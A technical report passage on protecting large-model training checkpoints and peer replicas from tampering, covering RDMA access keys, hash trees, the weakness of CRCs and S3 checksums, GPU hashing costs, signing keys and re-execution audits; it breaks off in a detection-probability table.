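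Published tests of recovery systems provide little evidence about altered replicas. *FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) compared eight recovery methods across seven ways of dividing up training work. In one setup with eight GPUs, restoring from copies in peer memory was fastest, at about 17 milliseconds. But every fault in the tests was a crash, and the researchers write that the methods "assume sane survivors". A fast restore in such a test shows that a replica was available, but not whether the system would detect an altered one.

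### Remote direct memory access

Many training clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's processor. Gemini sends its checkpoints to peers this way, according to Bhardwaj and colleagues. The transfers are fast partly because software on the receiving machine doesn't handle each write, but as a result it can't inspect or log the writes.

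Access keys control which memory other machines can reach. Before a transfer, a program registers a buffer with its network card and chooses whether other machines may read it, write to it or both. The card issues a key for the buffer, and every remote request must include it. The card also checks that the request stays within the buffer, that the buffer's permissions allow the operation and that the owner has associated the connection with that buffer.

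These checks stop machines from accessing memory that hasn't been shared with them, but a machine that received a valid write key can still use it again after the replica is complete. In ordinary RDMA traffic, the key is also unencrypted, so anyone who can read the traffic can copy it.

ReDMArk, a 2021 study by researchers at ETH Zurich, showed how attackers could get around these protections. The researchers inserted packets into other machines' connections and gained unauthorized access to memory, partly because some network cards generated predictable keys. Random keys are harder to guess, but they don't protect against an attacker who can read the traffic. Some newer cards can encrypt and authenticate RDMA traffic in hardware, which protects against both guessed and copied keys, but operators have to check whether their cards support this and turn it on. Encryption can't stop a compromised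 peer that has a valid key and a legitimate connection.

### Protecting memory that has to stay writable

The simplest protection is to withdraw write access as soon as the replica is complete. The receiving machine can cancel the buffer's key and issue a new one for the next checkpoint. Better still, the receiving machine could fetch the data itself. The sender would open its staging buffer for reading only, and the receiver would copy the shard into memory that no other machine can reach. A replacement machine could later fetch the replica in the same way. No machine would then need remote write access to another's memory, although every transfer would need a signal to the receiver that the data is ready.

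Isolation within the receiving machine also helps protect replicas. If a daemon runs under its own user account and keeps the replicas in its own private memory, a compromised training process can't change them directly. The daemon could also refuse to replace a replica until the job has committed a newer checkpoint. This would imitate write-once storage for a few minutes, although root could still override the rule. HyperPod's memory daemon might be able to enforce such a rule, but AWS does not document one. A RAM disk shared by the job and the Replicator offers less separation, because the job needs write access to save its checkpoints.

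With a separate key for each machine, authenticated transfer would let the receiver confirm which machine sent a shard and that nobody changed it on the way. But if an intruder had altered the replica on a peer, the transfer from that peer during recovery would still pass authentication. To detect this, the replacement machine has to compare the data with a digest from the original rank, stored somewhere the peer can't change.

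### Checkmate's separately computed copies

Bhardwaj and colleagues' Checkmate system produces a second copy of the training state without reading it from the GPUs. Network switches send a duplicate of each step's final gradients to a separate group of machines without GPUs, called shadow nodes, which apply the same optimizer updates to their own copy of the model. The researchers designed Checkmate to make checkpointing at every step practical. They do not propose it as a check against tampering, so that use is an inference from the design.

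The inference is reasonable because the shadow copy doesn't depend on the weights in GPU memory. Suppose an intruder adds 0.01 to one weight on the training machines. The altered model will then produce slightly different gradients, but both copies apply the same gradients, so the difference between them remains. Weight decay shrinks it only slowly. At the earlier example's rate of 0.001% per step, about 0.009 would be left after 10,000 steps. An operator could still discover the change days later by comparing the two copies. The comparison would also reveal changes to a staging buffer or a stored checkpoint.

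This check would miss false gradients, since they would affect both copies. It would also miss a tampered checkpoint if the operator used it to start both the training machines and the shadow nodes. An intruder on a shadow node could also alter the shadow copy, leaving the operator with two conflicting copies and no way to tell which is right. The digests from earlier saves could help by showing whether the two copies matched at the last save.

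The comparison also needs some tolerance, because GPUs and CPUs can round differently. In a test with an image model, the weights and optimizer states on the two sides agreed to the eighth decimal place after every step. Digests match only if every bit is identical, so an operator would have to compare the numbers themselves, which means moving far more data. An attacker could hide changes smaller than the tolerance, although these would probably have little effect on the model.

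Checkmate cannot yet do this for many of the largest runs because it does not yet support FSDP and ZeRO, two common methods of dividing the weights and optimizer state among GPUs. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it on 12 training machines and up to four shadow nodes. For a run like Llama 3's, they estimate that the shadow nodes would use 166,000 machine-hours, or about 128 machines for 54 days. That is a modest expense beside the run's 16,384 GPUs, particularly if the same machines also provide a checkpoint at every step.

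## Naming checkpoint data by its hash

A job with a trusted digest can check a shard from any source, including a peer's memory, a shared file system or a storage bucket. Content addressing uses this property by storing each piece of data under its own digest. One short digest then identifies the whole checkpoint.

### Digests as names, and the manifest that lists them

A name such as `step-5000/shard-0007` identifies a shard's place in the run but not its contents. With content addressing, the job hashes the shard before uploading it and puts the digest in its name, as in `sha256/7be4…`. Changed data would have a different digest and therefore a different name. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), a paper from Intel Labs, describes this as "making tampering immediately detectable".

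That is true only if the reader hashes what it receives. Object stores don't normally compare an object's name with its contents, so someone with write access can store different bytes under an existing digest. A reader that relies on the name alone will load them.

Naming shards by their digest removes one weakness of conditional writes. An attacker can't claim a future shard's name in advance, because the name is the digest of data that doesn't exist yet.

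Content-addressed storage also keeps identical data only once. This saves little space in a full training run, because the optimizer changes nearly every weight at every step, so checkpoints taken an hour apart share almost no data. Fine-tuning with most layers frozen would benefit more.

Digests alone don't show which shard goes where, so the job also writes a manifest listing each shard's path, length and digest. The manifest should also include the step number, a run identifier and the name of the hash function, and it needs an entry for the map of tensor locations. The entries must be in a fixed order, such as sorted by path, because reordering them would change the manifest's digest. The software then hashes the manifest to get the root digest. A job with a trusted copy of the root digest can check the manifest against it, then check every shard against the manifest. This also catches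 genuine shards from an earlier step.

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, has a tool that uses a similar method for finished models. The tool hashes all of a model's files and writes the result to a manifest, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*.

### A hash tree over four shards

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, replaces the flat list with pairs. Let H be the hash function, let ‖ mean joining two pieces of data, and let A, B, C and D be four shards. The software first computes a digest for each shard:

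a = H(0 ‖ A), b = H(0 ‖ B), c = H(0 ‖ C), d = H(0 ‖ D).

It then hashes neighbouring digests together until one remains:

p = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b), q = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d), root = H(1 ‖ p ‖ q).

The leading 0 and 1 distinguish shards from joined digests. Without them, someone could present the 64 bytes a ‖ b as a shard, because those bytes would hash to p.

Suppose someone changes shard C. The digests below are invented and shortened to four characters.

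| Value | Covers | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | A | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| b | B | c210 | c210 |
| c | C | 7be4 | 05d1 |
| d | D | 98ac | 98ac |
| p | A and B | e6b7 | e6b7 |
| q | C and D | 41f0 | bd38 |
| root | all four | a95c | 1e72 |

A verifier that trusts only the root a95c computes 1e72 instead, so something has changed. To find the change, it fetches the original p and q from storage and confirms that they are genuine by checking that they hash to a95c. Of the digests it computed itself, only q differs from the original, so the change is in C or D. It repeats the procedure one level down and finds that C has changed. With 2,048 shards, the search goes through 11 levels and fetches 22 digests.

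A rank can also check its own shard without seeing the others. The rank that loads C needs only d and p to recompute the root. With 2,048 shards, it would need 11 digests, or 352 bytes.

For whole shards, the tree is a small gain, because a flat list of 2,048 digests takes up only 64 KiB. It becomes useful when the software divides shards into smaller chunks. In chunks of 4 MiB, the 5.67 TB example has about 1.35 million digests, which take up 43 MB. A rank can then verify each chunk separately, and after tampering the operator can replace just the changed chunks and see which tensors they belong to. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) uses blocks of only 8,192 bytes. At that size the example would have 692 million digests, or 22 GB, so it would make sense to keep only the upper levels of the tree.

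### Why a CRC does not stop an attacker

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is a common kind of checksum that treats the data as one very long number, divides it by a fixed divisor using a special arithmetic, and keeps the remainder. An attacker can change the data and then adjust it to restore the original remainder. In ordinary division, for example, dividing 4,821 by 97 leaves a remainder of 68. Someone who wants to store 9,821 instead gets a remainder of 24, so they add 44 and store 9,865, which also leaves 68.

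The same correction works on a real CRC. With a 64-bit CRC, an attacker can make almost any change to a shard and then restore the old CRC by adjusting eight other bytes, the size of two full-precision weights. The calculation needs no secret and takes little time. CRCs still work well against faulty disks and networks, because a random error has only about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of leaving a 64-bit CRC unchanged.

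SHA-256 has no known structure that allows such a correction. For MD5 and SHA-1, two older cryptographic functions, nobody has a practical way to match the digest of a file that someone else has already written, but researchers can construct two different files with the same digest. An insider who can influence what goes into a checkpoint might exploit this, so neither function is a good choice for a new system.

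### What S3's ETags and checksums prove

S3 attaches an ETag, a short string, to every object. According to AWS's *Checking object integrity for data uploads in Amazon S3*, the ETag is an MD5 digest of the data only if the object arrived in a single upload and is either unencrypted or encrypted with S3's own managed keys. It is not an MD5 digest if the object is encrypted with customer-provided keys or keys from AWS's key management service. Many programs treat the ETag as an MD5 digest anyway, which is often wrong.

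S3 computes the ETag of an upload sent in parts by hashing each part with MD5, joining the results, hashing them again, and adding a dash and the number of parts. A 2.8 GB shard therefore gets an ETag ending in "-334" when sent in 8 MiB parts and a different one ending in "-42" when sent in 64 MiB parts. ETags can still keep two jobs from accidentally overwriting each other's updates, because a client can ask S3 to replace a pointer file only if its ETag is unchanged. But AWS requires only read and write permission for such a request, which a thief with the job's credentials would have.

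S3 also stores a separate checksum with each object. Since April 2026, customers have been able to choose from ten algorithms, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports five additional checksum algorithms* (2026). If the client doesn't provide a checksum, S3 computes a 64-bit CRC called CRC64NVME. An object uploaded in parts can have either a full-object checksum, which covers all its data, or a composite checksum, which is a checksum of the parts' checksums. The second column of this table follows AWS's documentation.

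| Algorithms | Full-object value for an upload in parts | Protection against a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| CRC-32, CRC-32C, CRC64NVME | yes | none |
| XXHash64, XXHash3, XXHash128 | no | none |
| MD5, SHA-1 | no | weak |
| SHA-256, SHA-512 | no | strong |

Only the CRCs provide a full-object checksum, because S3 can calculate the CRC of the whole object from the CRCs of its parts. The same arithmetic makes a CRC easy to forge.

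AWS warns that an object's composite checksum can change when the object is copied, even if the data hasn't, because S3 may copy it in a single operation and store a direct checksum instead. If an operator copies checkpoints to a locked bucket, a program that compares the two values could therefore report tampering where there was none. Separately, if a client requests SHA-256 when it completes a multipart upload but didn't request it when starting that upload, S3 accepts the value but neither checks nor stores it.

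The simplest way to avoid both problems is to upload each shard in a single request with its SHA-256 digest. S3 allows up to 5 GB per request and rejects the upload if the data doesn't match the digest. For objects already in storage, S3's batch service can compute full-object SHA-256 digests, so an operator could audit hundreds of locked checkpoints against their manifests without downloading them.

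In a post on this service, AWS writes that a changed checksum makes it clear when "corruption or tampering has occurred". The claim about tampering is wrong for CRCs, which are among the algorithms AWS lists. Even SHA-256 doesn't help if the reader relies on the checksum that S3 stores. According to AWS, S3 keeps the checksum in the object's metadata and returns it with each download. If an attacker uploads a false shard, S3 stores the correct checksum for that shard, and every later download passes the check. The stored checksum can therefore show only that the upload arrived intact and that the storage hasn't damaged the data since.

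### Hashing data as it passes

A checkpoint writer can hash data in the same pass that writes it by sending each buffer to the hash function and then to storage. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks and carries only 32 bytes of intermediate result from one block to the next, so the digest is ready soon after the last byte. S3 supports this with trailing checksums, which the client sends at the end of an upload.

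Digest names don't combine well with single-pass uploads, because the client has to name the object at the start of the request but knows the digest only at the end. The job must either hash the staging buffer before uploading, which also leaves the least time for undetected changes, or upload under a temporary name and copy the object to its digest name afterwards.

If a shard has a single digest, the loader can check the data only after the last byte has arrived, so it would have to hold all 2.8 GB in memory before using any of it. If each 4 MiB chunk has its own digest, the loader can check each chunk as it arrives and release it for use immediately.

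The loader must use the same bytes that it hashed. Spoczynski and Melara publish a sample loader that reads a file, hashes it on the GPU and then has PyTorch reopen the file by its path. Someone with write access could replace the file between the two reads. Their paper aims to close this kind of gap between checking a file and using it.

### Identical tensors with different digests

A digest depends on the exact bytes, so two files with identical weights can have different digests. Saving the tensors in a different order changes the digest, and so does a new version of the file format, different padding or another way of recording tensor names. If a run restarts on 1,024 ranks instead of 2,048, its next checkpoint is split at different file boundaries, so none of the new shards can match an old one even if no weight has changed.

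Tensor digests, like those in Jeon's test software, solve part of this problem because they don't depend on the layout of the file. When a tensor is split across several ranks, the software can hash fixed blocks of it, such as every 1,024 rows, and use the hashes as the leaves of a tree. As long as each rank holds complete blocks, the root is the same for any number of ranks.

Gan and Ghodsi offer three ways to divide and hash a model, which will generally give different digests for the same weights. One copies all layers into a continuous stretch of memory and cuts that into blocks, another starts new blocks at each layer, and the third computes a separate root for each layer and then combines the roots. A manifest therefore has to record which method the software used.

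Their system also supports lattice hashing, which adds block digests together instead of pairing them in a tree. It divides each digest into 16-bit numbers and adds the corresponding numbers of all blocks, discarding anything above 16 bits. The order of addition doesn't matter, so ranks could add up their own blocks separately and combine the totals. The software hashes each block's index along with the block to stop an attacker from rearranging blocks.

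However, Gan and Ghodsi use 64-byte digests, whereas the Facebook library they followed uses digests of at least 2,048 bytes. Known attacks on this kind of sum require much less computation as the digest shrinks, so a hash tree is the safer choice for checkpoints.

### What hashing costs

At an assumed 2 GB per second per processor core, hashing a 2.8 GB shard takes 1.4 seconds. All 2,048 ranks can hash their shards in parallel, so the whole checkpoint also takes 1.4 seconds, compared with about 47 minutes for a single core hashing all 5.67 TB. With a save every 30 minutes, each rank would use one core for less than 0.1% of the time.

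Actual speeds depend heavily on the software and the processor. Recent processors have special instructions for SHA-256, and the operating system's version uses them, according to CryptoHives' *Windows X64 AMD Ryzen 5 7600X Hash Benchmarks*. BLAKE3, a newer cryptographic function, is fast because it is itself a hash tree over small chunks, so one core can process several chunks together and several cores can share one file. In CryptoHives' tests, a native version was about 1.4 times as fast as the alternative on small inputs and about 12 times as fast on large ones.

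| Basis | GB per second | One 2.8 GB shard | 5.67 TB on one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 2.0 | 1.4 s | 47 min |
| SHA-256, estimate by Spoczynski and Melara | 1.4–2.8 | 1.0–2.0 s | 34–68 min |
| BLAKE3 in Go, with assembly code | 2.1 | 1.3 s | 45 min |
| BLAKE3 in Go, without assembly code | 0.49 | 5.7 s | 3 h 13 min |
| Slowest function in Gan and Ghodsi's processor tests | 0.33 | 8.4 s | 4 h 45 min |

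The SHA-256 row is an estimate based on the researchers' statement that hashing 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take one processor 50 to 100 hours. The two BLAKE3 rows are measurements on 64 KiB inputs by a software project listed on Ecosyste.ms, which doesn't name the processor. The last row follows from Gan and Ghodsi's report that an 8.6 GB model took up to 26 seconds.

The assumption of 2 GB per second is therefore reasonable for good software on a recent processor, but a poor implementation can be several times slower. An operator can look up a particular processor in test results such as eBASH's *Measurements of hash functions on one machine* (2026), which gives speeds in processor cycles per byte. At 3 GHz, 1.5 cycles per byte is 2 GB per second.

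SHA-256 can't use several cores on one continuous stream, because each block depends on the result of the previous one. Dividing the shard into chunks lets several cores hash it at once. Sigstore's model-signing benchmark, for example, hashes 1 GB chunks in parallel on a machine with 48 virtual processors.

### Hashing on the GPU

Two papers from October 2025 propose hashing models on the GPU. Both methods are meant for systems that load data directly from storage or the network into GPU memory, bypassing the main processor. Gan and Ghodsi also want to make checks fast enough to run before every use. They cite an intern's sabotage of internal models at ByteDance as a reason not to rely on a single check.

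Sentry gives each GPU thread one 8,192-byte block to hash. A second program then combines the digests in pairs until only the root is left. The researchers tested it on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory, and compared it with sequential hashing on a 64-core AMD processor. The fastest method in most tests reads the layers in place. Its speed ranged from 11 times that of the processor, for a small GPT-2 model with SHA-256, to 269 times, for the 1.6-billion-parameter version with SHA3. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, SHA-256 ran up to 52.4 times as fast.

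These ratios overstate the GPU's practical advantage. The processor hashed the data as a single stream, so most of its 64 cores were idle. If the data were split into chunks and hashed on all 64 cores, the processor might come close to the A100's speed for SHA-256. The ratio for SHA3 is also raised by the processor's slower SHA3 hashing, since it has special instructions for SHA-256.

The GPU is still fast in absolute terms. If the 26-second processor time belongs to the SHA3 test, the GPU took about 0.1 seconds, or roughly 89 GB per second. At that rate, a 2.8 GB shard would take about 0.03 seconds, short enough to finish before the next optimizer update. The method also uses only 54 MB of memory beyond the 8.6 GB model. Copying all layers together first takes another 8.6 GB, which many training GPUs couldn't spare.

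Spoczynski and Melara designed their system for Intel GPUs. It can divide a model among several GPUs, combine their digests into one tree, and process models larger than GPU memory one chunk at a time. They claim it takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, or more than 1,000 GB per second, but report no timings. The RTX A6000 can read its own memory at only 768 GB per second.

The two systems make different security assumptions. Sentry assumes that an attacker changes the data before it reaches GPU memory, and that the signing and verifying machines are secure. It therefore can't detect changes made by an intruder who controls the verification software on a training machine. It also checks tensors only after the loader has decoded them, so a job that reads pickle files would still need to check each file's digest before loading it.

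Spoczynski and Melara treat the host's operating system, the storage and the connection to the GPU as potentially hostile. They trust the GPU and Intel TDX, a processor feature that isolates a virtual machine from the rest of the host. But extending that isolation to the GPU requires another feature, TDX Connect. They list hardware proof of the result and tamper-proof verification as future capabilities that depend on TDX Connect.

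For most training runs, CPU cores can hash the checkpoint fast enough without interrupting the GPUs, so the main reason to hash on the GPU is to protect the copy in host memory as well.

### Where the verifier gets the root digest

As with Jeon's manifests, a digest used as a name helps only if the verifier gets it from somewhere the attacker can't write. An intruder who can edit both the stored data and the pointer to the latest root can direct the job to a false checkpoint in which every name matches its contents.

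Software can easily omit the comparison, as Spoczynski and Melara's sample loader does. It marks a model as verified once it has computed the hash, and it checks signatures only if the caller supplies keys. Without keys, it would accept any file.

With content addressing, the operator has to protect only the 32-byte root instead of 5.67 TB of data. The operator could store the root in a locked bucket in another account, for example, or in a database outside the training cluster. The training job should be able to add new roots but not replace old ones. An intruder with the job's credentials could still add the root of a false checkpoint, so a resuming job also needs evidence of who created each root.

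## Signing a checkpoint when it is written

A root digest identifies a checkpoint, but anyone can compute one. Showing that a particular training run produced the checkpoint requires a digital signature. The signature covers a short statement containing the root digest rather than the 5.67 TB of checkpoint data, so an ordinary processor can compute it in about a millisecond or less. The strength of the protection depends on what the statement contains, who holds the key and what the signer checks before signing.

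### From shard digests to a signed statement

With an asynchronous save, signing could work as follows:

1. Each rank serializes its shard in memory, hashes it there and reports the digest with the shard's path and length.
2. The coordinating rank writes the map of tensor locations under a temporary name, builds the manifest from the reports and computes the root digest.
3. The coordinator sends a draft statement to the signer, the program that controls the private key.
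4. The signer checks the request and signs the statement.
5. The coordinator stores the signed statement beside the shards, and the signer adds a copy to a log outside the training cluster.
6. The coordinator commits the checkpoint and updates the pointer to it.

The commit comes last because, if it came before the signature, a crash between the two would leave a complete but unsigned checkpoint, which a job requiring signatures would have to skip.

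The signer can compare each signing request with its records of the run. The step should be higher than the last one it signed, all 2,048 ranks should have reported, and requests should arrive about as often as the run saves checkpoints. It helps if the ranks also send their digests directly to the signer, because an intruder in the coordinator can replace any digest that passes through it, and the signer would otherwise have nothing to compare it with.

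The signer could also read the shards back from storage and hash them before signing, to check that the storage system holds what the ranks reported. At the speeds assumed earlier, this would take about 140 seconds and keep 20 processor cores busy.

Deleting a checkpoint that fails a check would destroy evidence. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a gate that allows, quarantines or blocks each model before it enters a trusted environment. A signer could treat checkpoints the same way, and staff could then examine a quarantined checkpoint while the run continued.

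An attacker with write access to the checkpoint directory can't forge a signed statement but can delete the copy beside the shards, so the log keeps a second copy. The log can also reveal misuse of the key, because an entry with no matching save in the job's own record would mean that someone else had obtained a signature. A 54-day run that saves every 30 minutes produces 2,592 statements, which a program can easily compare with that record.

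### What the statement has to contain

Each field in the statement prevents a different substitution, provided that the resuming job compares it with the value it expects.

| Field | Substitution it prevents |
|---|---|
| Run identity | a checkpoint from another run of the same kind of model |
| Step | a genuine checkpoint under a false step number |
| Root digest | changed shards, or a mixture of shards from different saves |
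| Digest of the previous checkpoint's statement | a checkpoint added to the run's history or removed from it |
| Number of shards | a checkpoint with shards left out or repeated |
| Code and configuration versions | genuine state combined with altered software or settings |

The signature needs to cover the run's identity because developers often train several models with the same architecture, and their checkpoint shards have the same names and shapes. Otherwise, someone could replace the main run's checkpoint with one from an experiment on unfiltered data, and the signature would still be valid.

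The previous digest in each statement links the statements into a chain. *AMORT-V1* (2026), a design for industrial controllers, uses such a chain. Each signed record contains a hash-tree root, the hash of the previous record and the total number of entries. If a controller signs two different records for the same position, the pair is evidence of misconduct. A training run needs an exception because operators sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint and train from there again, which produces two legitimate statements for the same step. Adding an attempt number to the statement would solve this if the signer accepted a new number only after an authorized rollback.

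The link should cover the whole previous statement, not only its root digest. If an operator updates the training code at step 5,000 and has the same checkpoint signed again with the new code version, both statements will contain the same root digest. A link to the digest alone would not show which version the run continued with. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026), a theoretical paper on chains of authority, binds each record to its predecessor's full contents for this reason. It also identifies a record by its signer and contents, not by the bytes of the signature, which is a sensible precaution because some signature methods produce a different valid signature each time they sign the same contents.

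The number of shards removes an ambiguity in hash trees that fill an incomplete level by repeating the last digest. In such a tree, the shards A, B and C give the same root as A, B, C and C. The number also allows a quick check without downloading the manifest, since a PyTorch checkpoint from 2,048 ranks can't have fewer than 2,048 files.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates and metadata files, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the complete package, rather than only the weights, prevents this attack. In a training run, the equivalent files are the configuration, the data-loader state and the launch script.

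However, a code version recorded at launch can become outdated. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, Google, 2024) points out that many training libraries let staff add new data or code to a running process. The job would have to report each addition to the signer as a new version, and an intruder would not report theirs.

### Where to keep the signing key

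The location of the key determines whose compromise leads to false signatures. It also determines what can stop the run from signing.

| Place for the key | What an attacker must compromise | What happens if signing fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | any code in that process | the save stays unsigned, but no outside service can cause this |
| Agent on each machine | the job, to request signatures, or root access, to copy the key | one failed agent leaves the checkpoint without a full set of signatures |
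| Separate signing service | the service, or a job whose requests pass its checks | training continues, but new checkpoints stay unsigned |
| Short-lived key for a workload identity | the job's identity, the identity provider or the certificate authority | as for a signing service, and an outage at any of the outside services can cause it |

Keeping the private key in the training process is simple but gives the weakest protection. Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry, for example, copies the key into GPU memory and signs there. This fits their assumption that the signing machine is secure, but a training process loads a lot of outside code. If malicious code copies the key, an attacker can sign any checkpoint from any computer until the operator revokes the key.

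A signing agent is a small program that runs under its own user account, so the training process can request signatures but can't read the key. In a job with 2,048 ranks on 256 machines, if each agent signs only the digests from its own machine, an intruder with root access to one machine controls only eight shards, or 0.4% of the checkpoint. The statement for the whole checkpoint still needs a signature, so agents work best with a separate service that signs it.

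A separate signing service can keep its key in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures without releasing the key. Someone who steals the job's credentials can then get signatures only by sending requests that pass the service's checks. The operator can also block the stolen credentials without replacing the key, so earlier signatures remain trustworthy.

Developers who use short-lived keys don't have to protect a signing key for months. Chaudhuri and colleagues suspect that the burden of protecting keys is why few developers sign the models they upload to Hugging Face. With a workload identity, the cluster's identity system issues a token that shows which job is running. The job exchanges the token for a short-lived certificate, signs one checkpoint and discards the key. A thief who copies the key a day later gains nothing, but an intruder who still controls the job can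 obtain a new certificate for every save. It is therefore safer to give the signing identity to a separate service than to the training job.

If signing fails, training can continue and the job can keep saving checkpoints, but an unattended restart should not use the unsigned ones. At Llama 3's rate of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, a two-hour signing outage has about a 48% chance of including at least one interruption. After an interruption, the run would return to the last signed checkpoint and repeat about an hour more of training than usual, which is roughly 16,000 GPU-hours on 16,384 GPUs.

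When the signer is down, staff are under pressure to accept an unsigned checkpoint, and an attacker might cause an outage for this reason. A second signer in another location makes an outage less likely. The ranks can also send their digests to the outside log during an outage, so that the signer can later sign those digests rather than whatever the storage system contains by then.

### OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

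*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a public model-signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The format lists every file with its digest, and a single signature covers the whole list. The signature is in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.

That file has three layers, as Red Hat explains. The innermost layer is the list, written as an in-toto statement, a standard form for claims about software. The middle layer is an envelope that joins the list to the signature. The outer layer, called a Sigstore bundle, adds what a verifier needs, such as a public key or a certificate. Red Hat prefers one signature for all files because separate signatures would let users combine signed files that don't belong together. An attacker could similarly mix checkpoint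 shards from two training steps.

OMS works with ordinary keys and company certificates, but Sigstore recommends its own short-lived certificates. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that the training job obtain a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, a public record of signing events. A proof from the log lets users verify the signature even after the certificate expires.

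Sigstore's log doesn't stop an insider who controls the signing identity from obtaining a valid signature, and it exposes the signature only if someone at the company is watching for unexpected entries. Sigstore's claim that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name is therefore too strong. A public log would also let competitors see when a run saves its checkpoints, so the private Sigstore installations that OMS supports would suit most training runs better.

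The format covers only part of what a checkpoint statement needs. Its file list provides the digests and the number of files, but the format did not yet support custom fields, such as the step, when Maruseac and colleagues introduced it. Until it does, a job could write the run identity, step, previous digest and versions to a small file in the checkpoint directory, and the signature would cover that file along with the shards.

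So far, companies have used these tools mainly for finished models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, just before publishing them. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, tested a system that signs each model with the uploader's identity during upload, as OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes. In 2024, Google was also introducing signed records that tie its own models to the service account that trained them. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that the stricter levels of this scheme are hard to reach for models, because training takes a long time and is difficult to isolate.

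Signing a model at publication does not protect the weeks of training before it. If someone altered a checkpoint halfway through the run, the company would sign the resulting model like any other. Many users may also skip checking the signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that verification is still a manual step when companies download models to run them.

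### Signing during the run

A brief search of public documentation and source code turns up no training framework that signs its checkpoints during a run, although one may exist. The protections that frameworks do offer are more limited:

- Forgather's *distributed checkpoint abstraction* defines a manifest with the number of ranks, software versions, a hash of the training settings and an optional checksum for each component.
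- Kempner Institute's *Source code for kempnerforge.checkpoint.manager* checks who owns a pickle file before loading it and warns if other accounts can write to it.
- NVIDIA's *dist_checkpointing package*, part of Megatron Core, relies on PyTorch's restricted loader.

Forgather's manifest already has several of the fields that a signed statement needs, so adding a signature would be a fairly small change. Teams using other frameworks could call the OMS library after each save. Google's long-term goal is for frameworks to sign and verify models without developers having to change their code.

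*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, January 2026), a research platform, comes closer to signing during training. It produces a signed AI bill of materials, a record of what went into a model, for every training job. The platform records the datasets, starting model, training settings, software container and resources used. When training ends, it hashes these inputs along with the finished model, metrics and logs, then signs the record with a single key that belongs to the platform.

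The platform's guarantee holds only if users cannot run their own code on the training machines. They can submit only data, a model and settings for approved TensorFlow workflows, which rules out most research on large models. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who escaped from the container or stole the key could defeat the system, and they recommend keeping the key in a hardware security module.

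They measured the added time on a computer with one consumer GPU:

| Passes through the data | Training time | Time to create the signed record | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 s | 0.39 s | 3.0% |
| 25 | 58.5 s | 0.39 s | 0.7% |
| 100 | 230.8 s | 0.38 s | 0.2% |

The percentage falls because AIBoMGen signs once per job, however long the job lasts. A run that signs every checkpoint has to repeat this work at each save, but 0.4 seconds every 30 minutes would still be only 0.02% of the time. The test used small models, so it shows that collecting and signing the record takes little time, but not how long hashing terabytes would take.

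### Authentication codes for peer replicas

A message authentication code is usually a better choice than a signature for peer replicas made at every step. Each replica may last less than a minute, and only the job needs to check it. With a message authentication code, recovery also doesn't have to wait for a signing service or a log.

Some authentication codes are also faster than SHA-256. If one ran at 5 GB per second, it would take 3 seconds to check one GPU's 15 GB in the TierCheck test, instead of 15 with SHA-256.

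Any machine that can check tags can also forge them, so the machines should not all share one key. Each rank should have its own, with a copy in a key service outside the job. A peer that stores another rank's shard and tag then can't make a new tag for that shard. If the rank's machine fails, the service gives the key to the replacement machine, which checks the peer's replica before using it.

The tag should also cover the run identity, rank and step, so that a peer can't return an old replica or another rank's shard undetected. Many fast message authentication codes need a number that never repeats under the same key, since a repeat can help an attacker forge tags. If the step number is used for this, the key service should issue new keys after every resume, because a resumed run repeats some of its steps.

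A shared key cannot show which machine made a change. Suppose machine A sends a shard and its tag to machine B, which also has the key so that it can check the shard on arrival. If investigators later find a false shard with a valid tag on B, they cannot tell from the tag whether A sent it that way or B altered it and computed a new tag. A signature made with A's private key would distinguish the two cases. The job should therefore sign a replica like any other checkpoint when copying it to permanent storage.

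### When the training job itself is compromised

The main objection to signing is that the signer will sign weights that an intruder altered before the job hashed them. Google assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure when it argues for signing models during training, and Fogel and colleagues state a similar limit for their verifier.

The objection is correct, but the signature still helps to contain the damage. It shows that the job submitted this exact state at this point in its history and that nobody has changed it since. If an intruder enters the job on day 20, the signed statements from day 19 still identify genuine checkpoints, because a separate signer won't sign new versions of earlier steps. The operator can then return to one of those checkpoints. Without signatures or locked copies, the intruder might have altered the earlier checkpoints too.

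A separate signer can also look for implausible changes. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and 100 steps between saves, a weight should move by at most about 0.01, so a change of 0.5 would be suspicious. This check would catch crude damage, but a careful attacker could stay below the limit.

Repeating part of the training is a stronger check. *SciCheck* (2026) divides a run into segments and records each segment's starting state, data and final weights. After each pass through the data, the trainer publishes the root of a hash tree over these records. A verifier then picks segments at random, repeats them and measures how far the results differ from the recorded weights. The random numbers that determine the choice are generated only after the root is public, so a dishonest trainer can't prepare only the segments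 that will be checked. *OVIG* (2026) also has the trainer commit to its states before an audit, but only after training has ended. An operator who wants to catch tampering during the run needs commitments made during training, as in *SciCheck*.

Random checks are more likely to catch an attacker who alters more updates. If the verifier repeats 1% of updates, the chance of catching at least one of m altered updates is 1 − 0.99^m.

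| Altered updates | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
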